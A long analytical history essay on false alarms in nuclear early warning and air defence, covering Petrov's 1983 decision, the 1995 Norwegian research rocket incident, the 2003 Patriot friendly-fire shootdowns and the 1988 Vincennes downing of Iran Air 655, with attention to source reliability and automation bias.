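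The count of five missiles is useful, but its value as evidence depends on a guess about American plans. A real attack could have begun with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership, or an American crew might have launched five without authority. The five might also have been the first of several hundred. Oko did not watch for submarine-launched missiles, so more could have been on their way than the satellites reported.

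The reasoning also protects only against small false alarms. If the Sun had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the same training would have given Petrov reason to believe the attack was real. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

But the low count was a very good reason not to hurry, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to retaliate. If Petrov was wrong, the Soviet Union would have lost some warning time and perhaps several cities or bases, but kept nearly all its weapons.

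Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. This base-rate argument was sound, since the superpowers were not then in any particular crisis. But it would have failed completely in a real surprise attack, which by definition comes when nobody expects it. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, calls political context only a partial safeguard for a related reason, because relations between countries can change very quickly and a severe enough accident can itself change how people see them. Petrov's superiors might not have shared his view, because the Soviet leadership had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981.

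Petrov's distrust of Oko, a new system, did not depend on any theory about American intentions. Oko's record of unreliability fully justified his distrust, so it was not algorithm aversion. But the same distrust applied to every warning from Oko, true or false, so an officer who relied on it alone would have dismissed a real attack as well.

Petrov also doubted the warning because it looked too good, a less familiar reason. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that it could have done so "under those circumstances". This was real evidence of a fault if he knew that the system could not properly give its highest rating in those conditions. But if he only felt that the result was suspiciously clean, it was his most dangerous reason, because a genuine launch seen clearly would also have passed every check.

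The visual picture was the best test available. A rocket should have produced a visible plume whether the attack was large or small, expected or not. But the picture came from the same satellites as the computer's data, so glare that corrupted the data might also have spoiled the picture.

Some accounts, including Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), add that radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov decided in under five minutes, which was too soon for radar to have confirmed them. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning. A missile from Montana needed about half an hour to arrive, so the radars would have had nothing to detect for roughly the first 15 minutes.

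### What the Soviet command would have done

In the popular version of the story, the Soviet Union was ready to launch on warning and Petrov was all that stood in the way. The BBC writes that Soviet protocol "would have been to retaliate with a nuclear attack of its own". Podvig disagrees, and describes a much slower procedure:

1. The satellite centre's alarm goes to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. Some alarms appear to travel the whole way automatically, with each post's assessment following behind.
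2. If the General Staff accepts the alarm, its duty officer sets up a conference call with the country's leaders. In Soviet times these were probably the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If the leaders agree, they send the preliminary command from portable terminals known as Cheget. In peacetime the launch system physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command makes it able to, but does not order a launch.
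4. The General Staff waits for proof of an attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders decide whether to order a launch. They might choose not to, for example if a single missile seemed to be an accident.

On this account, three command posts above Petrov could have assessed the alarm. They would also have had better evidence than he did, because after about 15 minutes the lack of radar detections would have begun to count against an attack. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and in 1978 the army's headquarters had cancelled one caused by training data. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have "pressed the button."

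Even if every post had believed the warning, nothing beyond the preliminary command could have followed before an explosion. Issuing that command would have been a serious step, and Podvig says the threshold for it was not especially high. It would also have authorised a reserve command post, under an arrangement connected with the Perimeter system, to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. But a reflection from a cloud cannot produce a nuclear explosion, so the requirement to detect explosions should have prevented a launch.

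Podvig traces the procedure to a government study in the late 1960s, which rejected launch on warning in favour of absorbing an attack and then retaliating. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union could expect to have weapons left after an attack. Its radars stood on its own territory and would detect an attack late. Satellites gave earlier warning, but the radars could not confirm it any sooner. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards launch under attack, at great expense, by making its missiles able to take off while warheads were hitting nearby silos. It still planned to wait for the first explosions before launching.

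### How good is the evidence for this?

Podvig relies heavily on a book by Valery Yarynich, a specialist in Soviet nuclear command, and on interviews with Gennady Khromov, who worked on Soviet weapons programmes for decades. Both were in a position to know, but their accounts are no substitute for the written procedures. Podvig also accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning. The leaders would have had to send the preliminary command and then order a launch without waiting for an explosion, which he considers very unlikely because of the risk.

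Podvig's view appears to have changed. In 2006, he wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had both apparently considered launch on warning worth its risks. Other specialists still describe it as part of Soviet planning. Dvorkin (2015) lists a "launch-on-warning strike" among the three types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War. This may be partly a translation problem, since writers often use "launch on warning" for a Russian term that properly means launch under attack. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) adds that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever explicitly adopted a strategy of retaliating only after an attack.

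The evidence still favours Podvig. The sources he uses describe a system that makes sense given Soviet geography, and nobody has produced evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act on the alarm. The claim that Petrov alone prevented a war is true only if several other things also went wrong, and there is no sign that any of them did.

### Soviet nerves in 1983

Those who think the danger was greater point mostly to the people who would have received the alarm. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had launched an intelligence operation called RYaN in 1981, when he was head of the KGB, to look for signs of an American first strike. Its reports were often exaggerated, and Chatham House says this made Soviet leaders demand even more of them. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to build missile defences. NATO was about to station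 new American missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

On 1 September, less than four weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Ground controllers had mistaken it on radar for an American reconnaissance plane. The pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground treated this as a reason to stop. The incident showed that Soviet officers could act on a mistaken identification despite evidence against it. However, shooting down one aircraft did not require the country's leaders to agree or to wait for proof of an attack.

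Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, argued that people throughout the Soviet system expected an attack and were ready to retaliate very quickly. He called Petrov's alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, feared that a confirmed warning might have persuaded Andropov's government that the Americans were about to attack and that it should strike first.

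Kalugin's scenario is harder for Podvig to answer than Blair's. Waiting for an explosion prevents mistaken retaliation, but it does not restrain leaders who have decided to start a war. Podvig replies that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the ability to destroy American strategic forces in a first strike. A first strike would therefore have been irrational, but frightened leaders could still have chosen it. There is no evidence that anyone in Moscow considered starting a war that night.

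Chatham House writes that the false alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", but also that the Soviet posture was believed to be launch under attack. If that was the posture, the first claim is too strong.

Petrov's call mattered most because he used it to deny the alarm. If he had said nothing, the posts above him would still have had a reason to check an unverified alarm, but if he had confirmed it, they would have had a computer warning of an attack, endorsed by the officer responsible for judging it, in a year when their leaders feared one. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers, would have confirmed it. Blair's view was similar; according to Chatham House, he believed that nobody had drilled Petrov to work through a checklist and treat the computer's result as final. No one can know whether another officer would have confirmed the alarm,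 but anyone on duty would have seen the same doubtful picture and the same small number of missiles.

A similar alarm might be more dangerous today. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, and it does not require that a warhead has exploded first. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep opponents guessing, and sees no sign that the basic procedure has changed. Russia also has fewer satellites for checking a warning. It began replacing Oko in 2015, and *Early warning*, a page kept by the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project, lists four of the new satellites as possibly working in January 2026. Reliable detection would probably require ten.

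### An order that one command post obeyed

An earlier malfunction suggests how Soviet officers treated automatic messages that no single person could stop. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles. Podvig, who takes the story from Yarynich's book, writes that the order apparently went to the force's central post and those of its armies and divisions, about thirty in all. Only one, a division's command post, obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure.

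This supports Podvig's view that Soviet officers did not trust their machines blindly. Petrov may have been less unusual than his legend suggests, since the crews of almost thirty command posts had also disbelieved an automatic message. But that message only ordered them to raise readiness, and it is not known how they recognised the mistake or whether they telephoned one another first. The result is impressive if each post decided independently, but much weaker evidence of the crews' judgement if the central post told the rest to ignore the order.

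The scepticism also carried a risk, because officers who ignored a false alert order might hesitate to obey a real one. The Soviet Union could tolerate this risk because it planned to retaliate after an attack had begun. A country that depended on launching before the first warhead landed would have had much more reason to train its officers to obey at once.

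## The Norwegian research rocket of January 1995

On the morning of 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a large rocket climbing from the coast of northern Norway. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it was taken for a possible American nuclear missile. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had faced reports of missiles that did not exist, whereas this rocket was real and the radar tracked it correctly.

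Dual phenomenology offers no protection against this kind of mistake. An infrared satellite watching Norway would have seen a real plume and confirmed the radar's report. *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995) reports that Mikhail Kolesnikov, chief of the Russian General Staff, boasted that three separate tracking stations had followed the rocket. Their agreement was excellent evidence that the rocket existed, but it did not show what the rocket was for.

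### What the radar could see

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a sounding rocket, which carries instruments up and falls back without going into orbit. Norwegian and American scientists, partly funded by NASA, launched it at 06:24 GMT from the island of Andøya. It had four stages, was 21 metres long and weighed about six tons. The Los Angeles Times' *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995) reported that the range there had launched just over 600 research rockets since 1962 and that this was the largest. It climbed to about 1,450 km and came down in the sea off Spitsbergen after some 23 minutes. It was never within 300 km of the Russian border.

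The radar that detected the rocket stands near Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula. Forden and two colleagues compared the flight with that of a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines. The rocket's first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but momentum carried its empty casing into view, where it trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then resembled a Trident flying on its second stage, and the nose cone came off at a similar height and speed. They consider it nearly certain that this pattern triggered an automatic alarm, though they inferred this from physics because Russia had released no official details.

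Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the radar forces, said soon afterwards that the rocket could have flown 3,500 km on a flatter path, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, well within that range, but the rocket was heading north, towards the pole.

### Why one missile might be feared

Russian officers had to consider that an attack might start with a single missile, although Petrov had reasoned in 1983 that nobody starts a war with five. A warhead exploding high above the atmosphere could blind the warning radars to the main attack behind it. Western officials suggested another possibility, that the explosion's electromagnetic pulse would disable the Russian command network. The Black Brant crossed the route that American ICBMs would follow from North Dakota to Moscow, a suitable place for such an explosion. Postol (2015), in *How a nuclear near-miss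 in '95 would be a disaster today*, writes that the events "exactly fit the template" of a blinding attack.

Russia had evidence against this, because its satellites were watching the American ICBM fields and should have shown no launches. Blinding the radars would make little sense if no ICBMs were on their way. But the main attack could have come from submarines, which those satellites could not observe. Postol writes that Russia had no working radars able to detect Tridents from the Atlantic or the Pacific. For the Atlantic this seems too strong, because two older radars in Latvia were still operating, and Postol's earlier paper with Forden and Podvig estimated that radar would have given Moscow up to ten minutes' warning.

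Russian leaders could wait to see whether the rocket carried a warhead meant to blind their radars, because such a warhead has to explode while it is high above them. Forden and colleagues cite a later report that the leaders followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its path, before ending the alert.

### Where the notification stopped

On 21 December 1994, five weeks before the launch, Norway's foreign ministry announced it in a note to the foreign embassies in Oslo. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) has published the text. The note listed one Black Brant XII, "a four stage configuration", and two small weather rockets, which would go up on unspecified mornings between 15 January and 10 February. To warn ships, it gave the areas where each stage should fall. The last stage's area was in the Arctic Ocean, about 1,800 km north of the range.

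An officer holding this note could have compared the launch site and direction with the radar track within minutes. But the note left out how high the rocket would go and that it was larger than any of its predecessors. It also gave no exact date, because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions. According to Higgins, the Norwegians announced the time on launch day over ships' radio and to regional air-traffic controllers. A missile-warning officer would probably not have been listening to either.

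The note did reach Moscow. The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice* reported that, according to Russian foreign ministry official Yury Fokin, his ministry had passed it to the Defence Ministry on 28 and 30 December. Fokin had an interest in blaming another ministry, but he gave specific dates and the Defence Ministry declined to comment. The note therefore probably stopped somewhere between the Defence Ministry and the radar crews. Podvig thinks the radar's operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, most likely never received it.

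The Russian Nuclear Forces Project raises another possibility, that the military registered the letter but nobody noticed how big the rocket would be. The operators would then have expected another of the small rockets that had been launched from Andøya for three decades. If so, the notification could have reached everyone who needed it and still failed, because it did not make clear how this launch would differ from earlier ones.

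### Yeltsin's briefcase

The world heard about the rocket through a false report. More than six hours after it had landed, a military source told the Russian news agency Interfax that Russian forces had shot down a combat missile. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story within about an hour.

The next day President Boris Yeltsin gave Interfax a different story. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* quoted him as saying, "I indeed yesterday used for the first time my 'black' suitcase." He claimed that he had immediately contacted the defence minister and the generals and had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end". Most writers take the suitcase to be the Cheget, the terminal for sending the preliminary command.

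Some of Yeltsin's statement was wrong or hard to reconcile with an emergency. He called the rocket "not so big", although it was the largest ever launched from the range. He also said the military had known within a minute where it came from and where it would land, which would have left little reason to convene the country's nuclear commanders. He had a motive to exaggerate, because the army was doing badly in Chechnya and he used the incident to praise its efficiency. The newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that the briefcase was a useful reminder to the West of Russia's power. None of this proves the story was false, since Yeltsin may have been boasting about something that happened.

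The most detailed account that accepts the claim is a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, reprinted in the Congressional Record with a Senate speech (Roberts 1998, *NATO Expansion*). It relies mainly on Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer. By Devyanin's account, the radar operators could expect a reprimand for a false alarm, but they also remembered the scandal of 1987, when Mathias Rust, a young German, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside the Kremlin. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty also preferred to pass the alert up rather than take the blame for a disaster. The alert then went to three briefcases, held by Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

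This account of how a doubtful warning moves up a hierarchy is believable, because at each level forwarding it is safer than stopping it. Devyanin knew how the equipment worked, but Hoffman's article does not explain how he knew what the radar crew was thinking or what the briefcases did that morning.

Other accounts agree about the briefcase but not about much else. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects many of them:

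- Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but subsided within minutes, and reportedly never reached the launch crews.
- Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".
- Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control specialist, believed that senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch.

Bruce Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces did receive a signal to increase their readiness, which is hard to reconcile with Sokov's version. The briefcase story is now part of the standard account. The US European Command presents it as fact, as does the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase*. This repetition adds little to the evidence, because the accounts may all rely on the same few sources. Forden, for example, supports the briefcase claim only with Yeltsin's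 own statement.

In 2015, for the twentieth anniversary, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas brought Norwegian, American and Russian participants together for the first time, at an oral-history workshop in London. In *The closest we came to nuclear war*, Pelopidas (2016) describes two conflicting memories of the 1995 event, "an alarmist and an untroubled one". Podvig's central point against Yeltsin, drawn from the workshop's report, is that no knowledgeable, disinterested source confirmed that anyone had activated the terminals on 25 January. This is weaker evidence than a denial, and the participants were recalling events from twenty years earlier. But a conference between the president and the military leadership would have involved several people and their staffs, so one would expect somebody to remember it.

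Podvig also cites some evidence that officers demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after the launch. His source is a 2014 message from Blair, who had earlier treated the alarm as serious. The timing would have been tight, because Yeltsin made the claim that same day, at the start of a trip to Lipetsk. But the terminal travelled with him, and a demonstration could explain why he spoke of it so confidently. The officers may have had a reason to arrange one. According to a 1997 report in Izvestia, a proposal was under discussion to put their service under the Strategic Missile Forces, and the rocket gave them a chance to show the president how useful they were.

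Yeltsin probably did not use the briefcase during the flight. The radar almost certainly raised an alarm, and Podvig accepts that news of the launch reached some command centre in Moscow, probably that of the early-warning army. Nobody has published a log or order that would settle how much further the news went.

Whether the three leaders conferred matters less than popular accounts imply. Standard procedure would have let them send the preliminary command at most, as in 1983, and no account suggests that they sent even that. In an interview with Russia Matters, Podvig rated the danger at 3 out of 10. Postol is more worried about the same alarm in a political crisis, when leaders who already expected an attack might not wait. That danger is real, but they would have to depart from their own procedure as well as misread the rocket.

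### Launch notices since 1995

Norway updated its notification procedures after the alarm, according to Podvig. In January 1999 Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket, and a spokesman for the Strategic Missile Forces announced the same day that it had posed no threat. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* took this as a sign that the Russian foreign and defence ministries were communicating better. It also suggested that the warning computers had become better at telling such rockets from missiles, but better communication is enough to explain the response, because Norway had again given notice.

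The main launch-notification agreement in force in 1995 did not apply to the Black Brant because it covered only American and Soviet strategic missiles. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any ICBM or SLBM, giving the planned date, launch area and area of impact. The notices go directly between the permanently staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, a much shorter route than a letter to an embassy.

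More than 140 states have joined the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct, including the United States, Russia and Norway but not China or North Korea. Members promise to announce their launches of ballistic missiles and space launch vehicles in advance. The code is a political commitment with no means of enforcement, and it does not expressly mention sounding rockets.

A third arrangement would have gone further. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced in September 1998 that their countries would share early-warning data, and in June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a joint data exchange centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together. The centre never opened, after disputes over matters such as tax and legal liability.

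Forden thought in 2001 that the centre would achieve little, because Russia would never believe that the United States would pass on warnings of its own attack. American defence officials conceded that in 1995 the centre would only have made it easier to pass on the notice of the launch. But the radar crews seem to have lacked that notice, so the concession is a fairly good argument for the centre.

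Forden's point about trust also applies to launch notices, because a government planning an attack could send a false one. But a notice is more useful than a bare assurance because recipients can check it against radar, which will show if a rocket announced as heading for the Arctic Ocean turns towards Moscow.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also provided for launch notices. Russia suspended it in February 2023 (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The 1988 agreement is separate and did not expire with it. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. It is less clear how reliably the two governments have exchanged notices since New START expired.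 The Russian military commentator Igor Korotchenko, quoted by TASS, called it "essential" to continue at least this practice, which suggests that some people in Moscow do not assume it will continue.

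## When operators acted on a wrong picture: Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

The nuclear false alarms offer little evidence of how people come to act on a wrong warning, because nobody fired a weapon during them. Conventional air-defence crews make similar decisions in minutes or seconds, using computer-processed radar data, and some have fired on aircraft that posed no threat. Unlike the officers at NORAD or Serpukhov-15, these crews had the authority to fire, and they often had reason to think they were the target.

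During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The Patriot crews acted on wrong information from their computer, while the Vincennes crew misjudged an aircraft that their computer was tracking correctly.

### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

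A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In Iraq its job was to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly at them. They had about a minute to decide. Their equipment sent an identification signal and received no answer. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

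The signal was part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which an aircraft's transponder replies automatically to a radio pulse requesting identification. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the battery could send and receive Mode 4, the encrypted version, but that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. It also found that the battery had no codes for Mode 1, a simpler version that all coalition aircraft used. If the transponder had lost power, it probably could not have replied in Mode 1 either, but the inquiry still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

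The lack of a reply misled the crew both directly and through Patriot's computer, which used it as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. When the crew treated the silence as confirmation, they were relying on evidence that the computer had already used. A view of the wider air traffic would have been a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

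The computer's other criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people nearby.

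US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew's instructions. The British explanation is more convincing, because a transponder can fail in any war, and a weapon that treats a missing reply as a sign of hostility needs another way to protect friendly aircraft.

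Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*). Nobody was hurt.

### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado shooting, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but keep the system in automatic mode. Patriot could then select a target but could not fire until someone returned the launchers to ready.

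On 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), there was no missile, and radar interference had produced a false track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker, found White's aircraft instead and killed him.

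Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes a more deliberate decision. Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and their matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two versions may describe the same order, since ordering an automatic battery to ready its launchers amounted to ordering it to fire. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports this reading. Unnamed Army sources told Riggs, a Texas television reporter embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, that the order set off an automated launch. They also said that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so there may be no record that could settle what the officer intended.

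The agreement among the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding writes that false missile tracks could appear when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the same fault produced the agreement, and this was a common-cause failure.

Neither Hawley nor the Central Command summary mentions a missing IFF reply from White's aircraft. In Hawley's account, the track the crew was judging did not belong to an aircraft, so a reply might not have helped.

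Riggs reports that the firing battery, Echo, had only seconds to act because the display showed a missile about to hit its position. The crew could have called up data showing whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. At another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 in White's flight changed to that of a missile. Alpha's officers had more time. They examined the flight data and held their fire, despite orders to launch.

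The next day Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on their own, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. That was apparently correct, since Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. But a crew that had learned to ignore its display would also have been less likely to stop a real missile.

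These crews had some warning. Before the invasion, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

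### How the crews came to trust Patriot

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its crews after the shootings. By his account, the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace, where objects are easier to misidentify. The Army therefore told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s.

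In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched Patriot to automatic. Critics later disputed how many Scuds it had hit, but the Army came away confident in the system. It then reduced crews' training and the experience it required of them. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that later tests showed Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army did not include this in crew training. The crews learned drills instead, and the Army's own board of inquiry criticised it for entrusting such a lethal system to "crews trained to such a limited standard".

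Meanwhile the job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising one. An operator learns how the system behaves by carrying out each step, but a supervisor has to notice the rare occasion when the computer is wrong, often after uneventful hours, and needs to understand how it reached its answer. Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control. He writes that officials had treated little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as enough to meet that requirement.

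Hawley attributes the shootings to automation bias but puts most of the blame on the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and trained its crews. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, so he had some stake in this explanation. The Army's board and the Defense Science Board did not have that stake, but they also criticised how crews had learned to use the system.

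The base rate gave the crews good reason for doubt, since friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Shooting down two aircraft was an error rate of only about 1 in 20,000 flights, but because there were so few real missiles, those two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements. Crews could not work this out during an attack, but the people who set the rules and classification criteria could have done so beforehand.

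The same settings may also have saved lives. Patriot probably hit all nine missiles, and none caused damage or casualties. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, but considered such a system a poor match for a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. The board was also "puzzled" that nobody had fixed Mode 4 IFF, which had performed badly in training exercises for years.

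Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time or information to overrule the computer. In this view, the mistakes began years earlier, when the Army and Raytheon settled the design before soldiers could try it and left problems until they were too expensive to correct. This fits the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had a minute to decide and no wider picture. It fits the events of April less well, because Alpha's officers did overrule the computer, but only after they had time to look at the data.

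The Air Force responded to the second shooting by forbidding Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army later added that requires an operator to approve each engagement explicitly. With it, crews could no longer fire a launcher just by readying it, as happened in April 2003. But explicit approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down believed they were firing at a missile. In 2017 Hawley wrote that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when they met situations outside their training.

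### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) estimates that the captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat.

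The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and displayed their positions but did not identify their type. An operator interrogating the airliner by IFF picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was sending a civilian code. The operator may have received a signal from another aircraft near Bandar Abbas, because the IFF device did not follow the target automatically and kept receiving signals from the area where the operator had first pointed it. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the combat centre challenged the identification.

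The crew's altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the officer reporting its track said it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. It was in fact climbing and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Three other crew members supported the report, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

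The Aegis recordings showed a steady climb. Radars on two nearby frigates also showed the airliner flying level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. The frigates therefore had independent evidence, but the crew had almost no time to ask for it after someone reported a descent.

The altitude data on the Vincennes correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew acted on a belief that contradicted it. This is close to the opposite of automation bias. It is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because nobody had decided that the radar was unreliable.

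Investigators never established why the crew reported a descent. Congress and the Navy pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit what they see to that expectation. According to Ding, later researchers found a combination of too much information and poor displays more plausible. Aegis showed altitude as a number but didn't indicate whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to remember earlier readings and compare them. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator. Someone may also have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was shrinking, for its altitude.

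*The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, a mix-up in the numbers that the computer assigned to aircraft. In Ding's account, the frigate Sides was tracking the airliner under a different number, and Aegis may have adopted that number automatically without alerting the crew. The airliner's old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending.

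This would explain why more than one person reported a descent, but it would also make the case less clearly the opposite of automation bias. The operators would have been trusting the computer's output without knowing that it had reassigned the number to another aircraft. The F-14 label also came from taking an instrument reading at face value. The contrast with Patriot is clearest in the altitude data, which was correct and available throughout.

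Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending probably did not determine the decision to fire, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, was not responding to radio warnings, and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he had earlier told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation contradicted him on both points.

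He may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway, but he undervalued the evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. He dismissed its position in a corridor because corridors cover more than half the Gulf and an attacker might use one as cover. But if an attacker had an even chance of being in a corridor and an airliner was almost certain to be in one, then by Bayes' rule the aircraft's position should still have roughly halved the odds of an attack. The civilian code should also have lowered the odds, because not every attacker would imitate it, even though any attacker could.

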